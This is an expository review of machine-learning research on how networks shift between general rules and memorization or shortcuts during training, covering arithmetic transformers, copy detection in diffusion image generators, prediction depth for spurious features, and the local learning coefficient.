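Nobody knows exactly which computation an image classifier ought to perform, but the right procedure for addition is clear. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a small four-layer transformer on 40,000 sums of two four-digit numbers. In 5% of the sums, every digit of the answer was wrong. For example, the data might include 3012 + 2473 = 7143, when the sum is really 5485. The model couldn't produce 7143 by adding, so it had to memorize it.

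The model first learned to add. By step 4,000 it gave the true sum for nearly all of the 2,000 mislabelled problems, although it had never seen those answers. After step 5,000 it began switching to the wrong answers from the training data. By the end it reproduced nearly all of them, but it still added new pairs of numbers almost perfectly.

Du and colleagues considered two explanations of how the finished model both adds and recalls memorized answers. In the first, which they call switching mechanisms, the model detects a memorized problem and skips the addition. In the second, selective outputting, it always computes the sum, then replaces it with the memorized answer if there is one. If the model skipped the addition, its middle layers should contain no trace of the true sum on the mislabelled problems.

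To look for one, they used the logit lens, which sends a middle layer's representation straight to the model's output step to show roughly what the model would answer if it stopped there. The lens involves no training, so unlike a probe, it can't memorize. They looked only at the first digit of the answer. On the mislabelled problems, the third of the four layers gave the correct first digit about 50% of the time and the memorized one about 10% of the time. In the final layer, these figures were about 0% and 100%.

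The 50% figure may reflect a partly finished sum, because a model that adds the two thousands digits and guesses whether there is a carry would also get about half of the first digits right. A simpler test is more convincing. When Du and colleagues gave the finished model a mislabelled problem together with the correct first digit, it produced the rest of the true sum almost perfectly, so it could still do the addition for problems that it normally answered wrongly.

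Du and colleagues also used a second task, with questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" To answer by reasoning, the model has to find the mentor first, but a memorized answer doesn't require that step. Yet when they deleted the information about the mentor from the model's representations, it became worse at giving its memorized wrong answers too, though less so than at answering by reasoning. So the memorized answers were partly built on the intermediate results of the general procedure, rather than stored in a separate table.

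Two other hypotheses concern how the model retrieves a stored answer. It might use the whole problem as a key, in which case removing any part of the key should make retrieval fail, or it might combine partial evidence from many parts of the problem. To test this, Du and colleagues switched off some of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the input to another. Switching off the heads that read the thousands digits made the model much worse at addition but harmed its recall of memorized answers less. Switching off the heads that read the hundreds digits harmed recall about as much as switching off the thousands-digit heads had, but affected addition only mildly. This pattern favours the second hypothesis.

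Du and colleagues traced some of the memorization in the upper layers to single neurons, the individual units whose outputs make up a layer. One neuron was active for sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000, both before and after the model memorized the wrong answers. But for the mislabelled problem 3536 + 4028, whose true sum is 7564, its activity dropped from 2.07 to 0.18 after memorization, which helped the model give the memorized answer, 6108. When the researchers restored the earlier activity in the upper layers, the memorized answers largely disappeared and held-out accuracy returned to 100%.

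These are small models trained from scratch, although a larger one with about half a billion weights showed the same order of layers on addition. Du and colleagues got similar results when 2% or 10% of the answers were wrong, but they expect general ability to collapse if the share of wrong answers gets high enough.

Finding a general representation with a probe therefore does not show that the model uses it to answer. In the finished model, a middle layer held at least part of the true sum even for problems that the model answered from memory. Someone probing that layer could conclude at every checkpoint that the model was adding, and miss the whole change after step 5,000. Whether a representation is used, and not just decodable, has to be determined for each example separately, because the same model uses its sum for a new pair of four-digit numbers and overrides it for a mislabelled pair.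 Comparing a middle layer's answer with the final one might help to find the overridden examples, but the two can also differ because the computation is unfinished at the middle layer.

### Why image generators copy late

Image generators are a useful test case because anyone with the training images can check whether an output is a copy. Most are diffusion models. In training, the model receives images with random noise added and learns to predict the clean originals. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time.

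The training objective actually favours copying. For a noisy input *y*, the prediction with the lowest possible error on the training set is a weighted average of the training images,

*f*(*y*) = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, with *w*ᵢ proportional to exp(−‖*y* − *x*ᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

where *x*ᵢ is a training image and σ is the amount of noise. Suppose the training set has only two "images", the numbers 0 and 10, and the noisy input is 6. With a lot of noise (σ = 10), the best prediction is 5.25, a blend of both. With little noise (σ = 1), it is 9.9995, almost exactly one of the originals. A model that learned this formula perfectly would end up at a training image nearly every time.

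Models don't start out near that formula. General rules and stored answers compete here too. Shared features, such as two eyes above a mouth, should form first because every face in the training set reinforces them, while only one picture reinforces its own exact details. If the model is large enough and training continues for long enough, the model can reduce the remaining error only by learning the individual pictures.

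Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, worked out mathematically where training can end up in a simple denoising network with one hidden layer. If the network has at least as many hidden units as training images, one solution gives each image its own unit, whose weights are a scaled copy of the image. If it has far fewer units than images, the images have to share units, and the weights describe what groups of similar images have in common. They confirmed both cases on photographs of faces. A network trained on 5 faces had recognizable copies of them in its weights, while one trained on 10,000 did not.

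This theory compares end points and doesn't cover the order in which a model reaches them, but it does show why the amount of data matters so much. In *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, Pham (2026) trained diffusion models on increasingly large portions of several image collections. As the training sets grew, the models produced a smaller share of copies and a larger share of new images. For larger networks, this shift happened at larger training set sizes.

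Dataset size should also determine how long the safe period lasts within one run. Attri and Guth's classifiers give a rough idea of the scale. They found that the number of passes through the data needed to reach 95% training accuracy followed

*t*(*n*) = *a* + *b*/*n*

where *n* is the number of training images. The constant *b* was about 75,000 for both true and random labels, but *a* was 10.3 for true labels and 34.7 for random ones. With 50,000 images, this gives about 12 passes for true labels and 36 for random ones. With 3,125 images, it gives about 34 and 59. The gap is about 24 passes either way, but each pass over the larger set takes 16 times as many steps, so the gap in training steps is 16 times as long. If image generators behave similarly, a larger dataset leaves much more time between learning the general pattern and copying. But these were separate networks trained on true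 or random labels, so the comparison is only a guide.

The safe period also varies between images. Large datasets often contain duplicates, and in Zhang and colleagues' theory, an image that appears many times can get its own unit in a network that otherwise generalizes. An average over the whole model could easily hide the memorization of a few heavily duplicated images.

### Spiky and balanced representations

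The theory suggests a way to detect copies from the network's internal representations. If a training image has its own unit, its representation should be close to zero everywhere except at that unit, a pattern Zhang and colleagues call "spiky". An image that the network builds from shared features should activate many units moderately, giving a "balanced" representation.

Their detector is the standard deviation of the numbers in the representation. If a layer has four units, the spiky representation (8, 0, 0, 0) and the balanced one (3, 1, 2, 2) have the same average, but their standard deviations are 3.46 and 0.71. Zhang and colleagues tested this on three large pretrained generators, using equal numbers of memorized and new images:

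| Training data | Spikiness: AUROC | Spikiness: copies caught | Earlier method: AUROC | Earlier method: copies caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION (Stable Diffusion 1.4) | 0.987 | 96.1% | 0.956 | 91.5% |
| ImageNet | 0.995 | 91.2% | 0.971 | 52.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.998 | 98.4% | 0.713 | 1.3% |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen copy gets a higher score than a randomly chosen new image, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The share of copies caught is measured at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of the new images. The earlier method in the table is the best earlier one that, like spikiness, doesn't need the text prompt. On LAION, a method that does use the prompt was about as accurate as spikiness but took twice as long.

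These scores are very good, and they hold for large models with quite different designs, which suggests that the simple theory is at least partly right. But all three models were already trained. Standard deviation also has the same scaling problem as Reblitz-Richardson's noise test. If a layer's activity doubles between two checkpoints, the standard deviation for every image doubles too, so a threshold from one checkpoint may not work at another.

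### Following the change across checkpoints

Jaziri, Mundt and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories*, trained a diffusion model on 4,096 photographs of celebrities. They counted an output as a copy if it was much closer to its nearest training image than to the second nearest. At many checkpoints during training, they measured how strongly the model's noise prediction responds to a slight change in its input in each possible direction.

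At intermediate noise levels, one direction came to dominate the others as the share of copies grew. At low noise levels, the responses instead became more even at later checkpoints. The same sequence appears while the model generates a single image, with one direction dominating for a while before the responses even out. This happens for new images too, but more strongly for copies. After one direction takes over, small disturbances have much less effect on a copy, as if generation were already bound to end at the training image.

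At the end of copying a training image, a model should respond evenly to changes in every direction, because it will produce the same image whatever the small details of the input and so treats any change as noise to remove. When it generates a new image, it treats some changes as legitimate variations, such as a slightly different smile, and responds less to those.

Jaziri and colleagues measure evenness with the effective rank,

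(σ₁ + σ₂ + …)² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

where each σ is the strength of the response in one direction. For strengths of 4, 0, 0 and 0 it is 1, and for 1, 1, 1 and 1 it is 4. Their detector, called JER, estimates this number once, near the end of generation, without calculating every σ. It takes about 71 milliseconds per image, compared with 41 seconds for following the whole sequence.

They report two scores, AUROC and AUPRC, on images kept out of the detector's calibration. AUPRC is based on precision, the share of alarms that are real copies, averaged over thresholds from the strictest to the most lenient. A detector that guesses gets an AUPRC equal to the share of copies in the test set. With DDIM, a standard method of generating images from a diffusion model, JER had an AUROC of 0.956 and an AUPRC of 0.895, while the best competing scores were 0.902 and 0.785. JER did less well on rectified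 flow, a related type of generator, with scores of 0.870 and 0.844. The slow method of following the whole sequence did better there, with 0.912 and 0.931.

AUPRC matters more early in training, when copies are still rare. At the threshold that Jaziri and colleagues chose for DDIM, JER caught 89.8% of the copies and wrongly flagged 11.4% of the other images. These rates and another accuracy figure they report imply that about a third of the test images were copies, so roughly 80% of the alarms were correct. If only 80 of 1,000 outputs were copies, as might be true at an early checkpoint, a detector with the same error rates would catch 72 of them but also flag 105 new images. Only about 40% of its alarms would then be correct, even though its AUROC would be the same.

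The growth of the dominant direction across checkpoints is only correlated with copying, but two interventions give better evidence that the direction contributes to it. When Jaziri and colleagues added a penalty on the dominant response during training, copying fell from 8.8% to 1.6% on average over five runs, though a standard measure of image quality got somewhat worse. In another experiment, they left the trained model unchanged and reversed the part of each generation step that lay along the dominant direction, which reduced copying at late checkpoints from 51.6% to 7.6%.

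Some false alarms may be hard to avoid. Pham found that near the transition from copying to generalizing, models also generate some images repeatedly even though they don't match any training image. He calls these spurious patterns. By measures closely related to JER's, they look more like copies than like ordinary new images. A detector could therefore mistake them for copies just when a developer most wants to know whether copying has started.

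The curves across checkpoints also don't show that the internal change comes before the copying. The dominant direction grows along with the share of copies. A developer who has the training set can measure that share directly by generating a few hundred images at each checkpoint and searching the set for their closest matches, which takes very little compute with 4,096 photographs. An internal score would be more useful for a training set of billions of images, where the search takes a lot of compute, or for someone who has the model but not the data.

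## Can the same approach catch a model learning a shortcut?

A developer can find a copied photograph by searching the training set, and memorizing wrong labels usually lowers accuracy on held-out data. A shortcut leaves no copy to find, and it doesn't lower accuracy on held-out data that contain the same accidental correlation. A measure such as ILDR, which rises as a network separates the classes on held-out data, would also rise as the network learned the shortcut, so the shortcut would look like progress.

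A shortcut may still be easier to compute than the intended solution. For example, detecting a metal token on a lung scan is much easier than telling a diseased lung from a healthy one. If the first few layers of a network already determine its diagnosis, that diagnosis may not depend on the lungs at all.

### Prediction depth

Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, turned this idea into a measurement using prediction depth, which Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur had introduced two years earlier. At each layer, they compare an image's representation with those of a sample of training images and let the 29 most similar ones vote on the label. The image's prediction depth is the earliest layer after which the winning label stays the same:

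PD(*x*) = min { *k* : *f*ₖ(*x*) = *f*ᵢ(*x*) for every layer *i* > *k* }

where *f*ₖ(*x*) is the winning label at layer *k*.

Suppose a six-layer network classifies digits as odd or even, and the votes for a picture of a 7, from layer 1 to layer 6, are even, odd, even, odd, odd, odd. The prediction depth is 4 because the vote stays odd from layer 4 onward. Now suppose every odd digit in the training set has a white patch in one corner. The images most similar to the 7 at layer 1 will probably be others with a patch, so all six votes are odd and the depth is 1.

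In a half-trained network, many votes are close to a tie. For tasks with two classes, Murali and colleagues discard any vote in which a class gets between 40% and 60% (12 to 17 of the 29 neighbours). If they discard a vote in any of the last three layers, the image's depth is undefined. The method needs only the training images and their labels, so a developer can use it without having clean test data or guessing what the shortcut is.

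### Stacked pictures

A spurious feature correlates with the label in training but is irrelevant to the task, like the white patch. The core feature is the one the network should use. The case for watching the early layers has three premises: networks learn easy features before hard ones, early layers tend to hold the easy features, and a spurious feature hurts only when it is easier for the network to learn than the core feature.

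To test the third premise, Murali and colleagues stacked two pictures in each image. The lower one was the core feature, such as a coat or a dress. The upper one was spurious, such as a 0 that always came with one garment and a 1 that always came with the other. A network could get every answer right from either half. After training, they blacked out the upper half and measured accuracy on the core picture alone. The table gives averages over four runs, with each kind of picture's average prediction depth in brackets:

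| Spurious picture | Core picture | Held-out accuracy | Accuracy on core alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane or car (6.8) | Coat or dress (3.9) | 99.12% | 98.95% |
| Digit (2.2) | Coat or dress (3.9) | 99.95% | 50.75% |
| Aeroplane or car (6.8) | Japanese character (5) | 98.91% | 98.30% |
| Digit (2.2) | Japanese character (5) | 99.97% | 50.48% |
| Aeroplane or car (6.8) | Digit (2.2) | 99.74% | 99.5% |
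| Japanese character with a patch (1.1) | Digit (2.2) | 99.97% | 68.78% |

The networks ignored the spurious picture when it was harder than the core one. When it was clearly easier, they learned almost nothing else, and their accuracy on the core picture fell to about chance. For each core picture, held-out accuracy was slightly higher with the harmful shortcut, so a developer who used that measure to choose between these networks would pick the wrong one.

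Results varied more in the last row, with a standard deviation of 20 points, because networks with different random starting weights came to rely on different halves of the image. The two halves have similar prediction depths in that row, so prediction depth doesn't predict which one a particular run will rely on.

### Early peaks in X-rays

Murali and colleagues then looked for shortcuts by plotting how many images have each prediction depth. In a set of ten Japanese characters, they added a white patch to each character, in a different position for each one. The average prediction depth was 1.06 with the patches and 5.25 without them. The network trained with patches got about 8% of the original characters right, compared with about 98% for the network trained without them.

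In two chest X-ray datasets, the images of sick and healthy patients came mostly or entirely from different collections. The plots for both datasets had a very high peak in the first four layers. Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most affect a prediction, pointed to areas outside the lungs.

A third X-ray dataset is a more realistic test because all its images came from one collection. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a chest drain, so a network can look for the drain instead. After one epoch, the plot had peaks at layers 4, 40 and 88. The first two barely changed during the rest of training, while images with undefined depth gradually joined the peak at layer 88. Grad-CAM heat maps showed that the early layers responded to drains and other irrelevant marks. The finished network had an AUROC of 0.94 when the sick patients had drains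 and 0.74 when they didn't, with the same healthy patients in both comparisons. This gap is consistent with the heat maps, although patients with drains may differ in other ways too.

In every dataset, the suspicious peak was visible by the second epoch, while the accuracy curves showed no sign of it. Stopping a long run at that point would save most of its compute. But this timing doesn't show that the peak comes before the network starts to rely on the shortcut, since a network can learn a very easy feature well before the first epoch ends.

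### An easy task looks the same

Ordinary digits have an average depth of only 2.2 even without a shortcut. An early peak therefore shows that the network found the task easy, but the reason may be an easy task rather than a shortcut. Murali and colleagues treat an early peak as suspicious when the task ought to be hard, as X-ray diagnosis is for trained radiologists. Someone has to judge how hard the task should be, then look at the regions highlighted in a heat map and decide whether the feature is legitimate. A chest drain is easy to recognize as the wrong evidence, but a texture that differs slightly between two hospitals' scanners might not be. Heat maps are also a weak basis for the decision. Adnan, Ioannou and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Shortcut Learning using Mutual Information*, cite several studies that found such explanations ineffective.

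The best control in the Murali study keeps the task fixed and removes the shortcut. The researchers trained networks to tell cows from birds in photographs where 90% of the cows stood on grass and 90% of the birds were on water. One network reached 97.2% accuracy on its training images but only 59.9% on test images with the backgrounds swapped. When the researchers balanced the backgrounds in the training set, test accuracy rose to 80.2% and the prediction depths moved towards later layers. So the peak in the early layers did depend on the background. But a developer who doesn't suspect the background has no balanced set to compare with. The researchers also judged the plots by eye, without a threshold, so the study gives no false alarm rate.

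### Why the easy feature comes first

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves a version of the first premise for a small network. Each input is a list of +1s and −1s. The label is +1 if the first two entries differ and −1 if they match, so neither entry alone predicts the label. The third entry is the shortcut, because it equals the label in a fraction 1 − λ of the examples.

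The network learns the third entry first, and its weight on that entry grows exponentially. Soon it answers most examples correctly and confidently. Those answers produce little error and therefore little further learning, which keeps the network from learning the true rule. The proof covers the extreme case where exceptions to the shortcut become vanishingly rare as the inputs get longer. Accuracy then approaches 100% on examples that fit the shortcut and 0% on the exceptions, even with about as much data as the network would need to learn the true rule if there were no shortcut.

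The outcome may be different when exceptions make up a constant share of the training data. LaBonte and Muthukumar's preliminary evidence suggests that the network then keeps the shortcut but eventually learns the true rule in a separate group of units. An early peak might therefore give a false alarm about a network that would later have learned the rule. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) argues that the feature a network prefers also changes with the size of the training set.

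### Which layers do the damage?

Prediction depth shows where an answer settles, which may not be where the harm comes from. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measured the harm by combining layers trained on clean data with layers trained on skewed data, in which a spurious cue nearly always matched the label. They divided each of four image networks into six blocks and trained the different combinations side by side, so that only the data differed. They then calculated two quantities from error rates on clean test images:

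encoding = error(all blocks skewed) − error(early blocks clean, late blocks skewed)

forgetting = error(early blocks skewed, late blocks clean) − error(all blocks clean)

Encoding is the part of the damage that disappears if the early blocks never receive the cue, and forgetting is the part that remains even if the late blocks never receive it.

In one experiment, a digit in the corner of each photograph served as a watermark. ResNet-18's error rate was 4.3% after clean training and 25.3% after skewed training. Its first four blocks accounted for about 85% of the encoding but only 5% of the forgetting. The error rate would therefore be about 7.5% if the first four blocks came from clean training and the last two from skewed training, and about 5.3% if the first four came from skewed training and the last two from clean training. Most of the increase in error occurs only when both parts of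 the network have trained on the skewed data.

The table shows the percentage of the total damage that each block of ResNet-18 adds when earlier blocks are already included. The small negative values are within the margin of error.

| Cue | Measure | Block 0 | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | Encoding | 2.4 | 10.5 | 26.1 | 45.6 | 15.7 | 0.1 |
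| Bird's background | Encoding | 6.7 | 11.7 | 18.9 | 27.2 | 35.4 | 0.4 |
| Gender, for hair colour | Encoding | 0.7 | −3.2 | 9.2 | 23.0 | 64.5 | 6.2 |
| Watermark | Forgetting | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 19.3 | 76.1 |
| Bird's background | Forgetting | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 28.6 | 67.0 |
| Gender, for hair colour | Forgetting | −0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 15.9 | 80.2 |

Across all four networks and these three cues, the last block accounted for 67–88% of the forgetting. That block is a single linear layer, so training it alone on clean data would remove most of the damage. "Forgetting" somewhat overstates the loss, because the layer below still held most of the information needed to recognize the object. Ketha and Ramaswamy found something similar in many of their networks trained on wrong labels. A probe for the core feature could therefore succeed at every checkpoint even if the network doesn't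 use that feature.

The two studies agree that networks encode a spurious cue before the layers where they stop using the core feature, but differ on how early. In these networks, which were pretrained on a large photograph collection, the first block contributed little, and the gender cue entered mostly in block 4. The dataset and the type of network explained more than 80% of the variation in where encoding happened. A developer who looked only at the first few layers might miss a shortcut that depends on recognizing a person's gender, because it might not cause a peak there.

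The comparison is limited because Tsoy and Konstantinov studied networks only after training and did not measure prediction depth. Their results contradict a general rule that harmful shortcuts are found in the first layers, but they don't show when during training each cue appeared.

### Warning before the damage

Adnan and colleagues tracked a different internal quantity during training, the mutual information between the input and the representation. This is roughly how many bits of information the representation contains about which input produced it. A network that relies on a white patch can discard everything except whether the patch is there, which takes one bit.

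Adnan and colleagues trained networks to separate odd digits from even ones, with a patch on every even digit. The mutual information rose at first and then fell sharply, and the loss on clean images grew after the fall began. When only some of the even digits had the patch, the fall was much smaller. When the network could use hair colour to classify faces as male or female, the mutual information levelled off lower than it did without that shortcut. The measure therefore works best on perfect shortcuts, which are the least realistic. They could calculate it only for idealized networks with infinitely wide layers, and an easy task could presumably cause the same fall.

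Monin (2026), in *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, directly tested whether measurements taken during training can warn of a shortcut before it affects accuracy. Small image networks learned to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, with a coloured pixel in the corner that revealed the answer. In many runs, accuracy with and without the pixel rose together for a while before a gap opened. Monin trained a simple classifier to predict whether a lasting gap of more than 5 points would begin within the next 200 steps. The classifier had no access to images without the pixel. It used nine quantities measured over the previous 100 training steps, such as the loss, the network's confidence and the size of its weights.

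On sets with equal numbers of "soon" and "not soon" examples, the classifier was right 71–74% of the time on new runs. The step number alone gave no useful prediction, so the classifier had learned more than the usual timing of gaps. In runs that never developed a gap, it gave false alarms at about 3% of steps when given the recent history, and at 75–82% when given only the current values.

This is better evidence of advance warning than an early peak, but the warning is still weak. Runs could last up to 12,000 steps, so a 3% false alarm rate could mean 360 steps with a false alarm. Monin left out runs in which the gap opened within the first 500 steps, so the results don't cover the fastest shortcuts. In more than half of the remaining runs, the gap opened within about 900 steps, less than one pass through the data, so checking prediction depth once per epoch would have been too late. On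 another type of network, the full classifier was right only 58% of the time, although a version that used only confidence and entropy (how spread out the predicted probabilities are) kept more of its accuracy. None of these measurements describes the network's representations, so the study doesn't show whether a probe would warn earlier or more reliably.

### Predicting which feature a language model will use

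Lovering, Jha and colleagues (*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, 2021) tried to predict whether a model would learn a shortcut before it was trained on the task. In their opening example, after training to classify whether one sentence implies another, BERT predicted that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer", because the two contain the same words. It made this error even though probes can recover who did what to whom from BERT's representations with over 90% accuracy.

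Their explanation is that a model uses whichever feature is easier to extract, unless the training data contain enough evidence against it. They measured ease by description length, which is shorter for easier features, and compared the two features with the ratio

relative extractability = MDL(spurious) / MDL(target)

where MDL is the description length and the target is the feature that determines the label. A high ratio means that the target is comparatively easy to extract.

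In an artificial task, a small network classified lists of ten numbers, and the spurious feature was whether the list contained a 2. When the target feature was whether the list contained a 1, the network performed perfectly even if counterexamples (lists with a 2 but no 1) made up only 0.1% of the training data. When the target feature was whether the first and last numbers matched, the target feature's description length was about 1,000 times that of the spurious feature, and the network kept relying on the 2 even when counterexamples were a large share of the data.

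The main experiments used 20 pairs of features in English sentences. In "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman", the target is whether the verb agrees with "teachers", and the spurious feature is that the noun just before the verb is singular. The rank correlation between relative extractability and the share of counterexamples a model needed was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5, another language model. When the target was the easier feature, the models could learn to use it without any counterexamples. Both models could learn every target on its own, so their failures came from competition between features.

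Unlike prediction depth, this method compares the spurious feature with the intended one, so it wouldn't flag a shortcut just because the task is easy. But someone has to name both features and label examples of each. Lovering and colleagues also let the whole model change while they measured description length, so their ratio reflects how readily a model can learn a feature, not just what a probe could find in a frozen representation. They acknowledge that a feature's extractability may not be what causes a model to use it. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the finding to reinforcement learning, using the same kind of measurement on GPT-2.

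A study of larger models is less encouraging. In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) wrote 155 physics problems in four versions each, changing only a detail that can't affect the answer. One problem asks for the kinetic energy of a moving object and mentions the area of the laboratory floor. Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, gave the right answer every time, but the probability it assigned to that answer fell by a factor of 2.8 as the stated area rose from 10 to 80 square metres. It was similarly sensitive on half the problems tested.

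A probe on the model's representation of the prompt predicted which problems these were with an AUROC of 0.760. A simple classifier based on the entropy of the model's next-word probabilities reached 0.727, and with only 135 problems the difference could easily be chance. When whole areas of physics were missing from the probe's training data, its score was no longer distinguishable from that of probes trained on shuffled labels. Switching off four attention heads in one layer cancelled the effect on 20 strongly affected problems, which is good evidence that those heads contribute to it, but the same procedure had no reliable effect in two other models. The study shows that a probe may add little to what a model's outputs already reveal. It can't show when the sensitivity formed, because all three models were already trained.

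### Suppressing one structure lets another grow

If a developer catches a shortcut early, the obvious response is to penalize it and continue training. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of intervention on a structure that seems useful. During training, some of BERT's attention heads come to focus on grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. This happened abruptly in all three runs, as the loss fell steeply. Soon afterwards, BERT became much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

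To find out whether the ability depended on the structure, they added a term to the loss:

*L* = *L*(missing words) + λ × (attention between grammatically related words)

A positive λ penalizes the structure and a negative one encourages it. The table shows results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three runs:

| Grammatical attention | Loss (lower is better) | Grammar test |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 |
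| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |

Suppressing the structure throughout training made BERT worse at grammar, which supports the view that grammatical ability depends on the structure. But the suppressed models improved sooner at first, with an abrupt drop in loss at around step 6,000, before the ordinary models had formed the structure. Chen and colleagues conclude that another strategy had been competing with grammatical attention and developed faster without it. They suggest that this other strategy treats a sentence more like an unordered collection of words.

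Suppressing the structure briefly at the start of training slightly improved the loss, although the advantage faded with longer training. After a longer suppression, the structure never formed in its usual abrupt way, even once the penalty was gone. Lifting the penalty while the competing strategy was forming had the worst effect, leaving the models worse on every measure.

The researchers could target grammatical attention only because they already knew about it and had software to label the grammar of every training sentence. A developer who penalizes a known shortcut would also need to check what the model learns instead, because that may be another shortcut.

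## What can be read from the weights and the loss landscape without choosing a property to probe?

A developer who doesn't know what a network might be learning can't choose a property to probe for, but can still study the weights or test how small changes to them affect the loss. Researchers describe the loss as a landscape, in which each setting of the weights is a location and the loss there is its height. Training moves the network downhill. If memorizing answers and learning general rules leave a network on differently shaped ground, a developer might be able to tell from the shape which it has done.

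### How much room does a solution leave?

The local learning coefficient (LLC) comes from singular learning theory, the mathematics behind developmental interpretability. It describes how fast the region of nearly-as-good weights shrinks as the standard for "nearly as good" gets stricter. Let *V*(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is at most ε above the current one. As ε gets small,

*V*(ε) ∝ ε^λ

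where λ is the LLC. The full formula also has a logarithmic factor, which changes more slowly.

Suppose a network has a single weight *w* and its loss is *w*². The loss stays below ε when *w* is between −√ε and √ε. The "volume" is the length of this interval, 2ε^(1/2), and the LLC is the exponent, 1/2. If the loss is *w*⁴, the length is 2ε^(1/4) and the LLC is 1/4. Making ε 10,000 times smaller shrinks the first interval 100-fold and the second only tenfold. If the loss doesn't depend on *w* at all, the interval doesn't shrink and the LLC is 0.

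*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) works through several such cases. The contributions of separate weights add up, so a loss of *w*₁² + *w*₂⁴ + *w*₃⁴ has an LLC of 1. Steepness doesn't affect the LLC, so 100*w*² has the same LLC as *w*². According to *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), the LLC is *d*/2 if the data determine all *d* weights of a model, and every direction that the data leave free lowers it. The LLC is therefore roughly half the number of weights that a solution needs. This makes it a plausible detector of memorization, because storing 3,000 sums should take many more weights than storing a procedure for adding.

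The LLC also has an advantage over Reblitz-Richardson's noise test, whose results change when the numbers in a layer get larger. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) cites a proof that the exact LLC stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates. Doubling some weights and halving others to compensate would therefore not change it.

Singular learning theory also relates the LLC to the choice between two solutions. In Bayesian statistics, which weighs every possible setting of the weights by how well it fits the data, the solution that wins is the one with the lowest free energy, approximately

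*F* = *nL* + λ log *n*

where *n* is the number of training examples and *L* is the loss. When two solutions have the same loss, the one with the lower LLC wins, a principle that *Patterning* (2026) uses to analyze which of two algorithms a network will prefer. Otherwise the result depends on *n*. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.010 and an LLC of 50, and a complex one has a loss of 0.002 and an LLC of 100. The simple solution wins up to about 70,000 examples, and the complex one wins after that. This resembles the efficiency argument of Varma and colleagues, with the LLC in place of the size of the weights. But ordinary training isn't Bayesian inference, and Hoogland and colleagues write that researchers still don't understand how closely the two correspond.

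### Estimating it with a random walk

Nobody can measure a volume directly in a space with millions of dimensions, so researchers estimate the LLC by sampling. They start from a checkpoint's weights and take many small steps. Each step combines a move downhill, a random push and a pull back towards the start. The estimate is

λ̂ = *n*β × (average loss during the walk − loss at the start)

where β sets how strongly the loss restrains the walk. If the checkpoint has a lot of room around it, the walk easily finds other points with a low loss, so the average hardly rises. The toy cases show why this works. With no pull, a long walk on *w*² has an average loss of 1/(2*n*β), which gives an estimate of exactly 1/2. On *w*⁴ the average is 1/(4*n*β), which gives 1/4.

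The estimate depends on the settings of the walk, and Hoogland and colleagues describe several ways it can fail. If the downhill moves are too large, the estimate explodes. If the steps are too small, the walk ends before the estimate settles, and if the pull is too weak, the walk moves to a better solution nearby. Settings that work on the final checkpoint can fail on earlier ones, so someone monitoring a new run would have to keep checking them.

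The theory also defines the LLC only at a minimum of the loss, which a half-trained network hasn't reached. Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates anyway by making the pull strong enough. But the pull and the random pushes have fixed sizes, so the estimate may change when the weights change scale, even though the exact LLC would not.

The method also needs a lot of compute. For a language model with only 3 million weights, 20 walks of 200 steps at every checkpoint took about 200 hours on one GPU. Using fewer walks cut this to about 2 hours per training run on a TPU, Google's chip for machine learning.

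### Stages in two small transformers

The language model had two layers of attention heads and nothing else. Hoogland and colleagues smoothed its LLC curve, divided training wherever the curve briefly levelled off, and then looked for changes in the model that matched the stages:

| Training steps | Change that matched the stage |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Predicts the next token from the current token alone |
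| 900–6,500 | Uses word order and learns common phrases of three or four tokens |
| 6,500–8,500 | Some heads start to attend to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Other heads learn to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text |
| After 17,000 | None found |

The heads from the third and fourth stages together form an induction circuit. If "Harlow Street" appears early in a text, the circuit helps the model predict "Street" when "Harlow" appears again. This is a simple form of in-context learning, in which a model uses information from its input without changing its weights. Training runs with other random seeds divided into similar stages.

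The LLC is useful here because researchers could use it to find these stages without specifying an induction circuit in advance, whereas restricted loss requires the frequencies of a known algorithm. But the evidence linking the stages to the circuit is that their timing matches. Hoogland and colleagues looked for changes after they had drawn the stage boundaries, and a network changes in so many ways during training that some changes are likely to match those boundaries by chance. They did not alter the loss landscape to see whether the circuit would still form.

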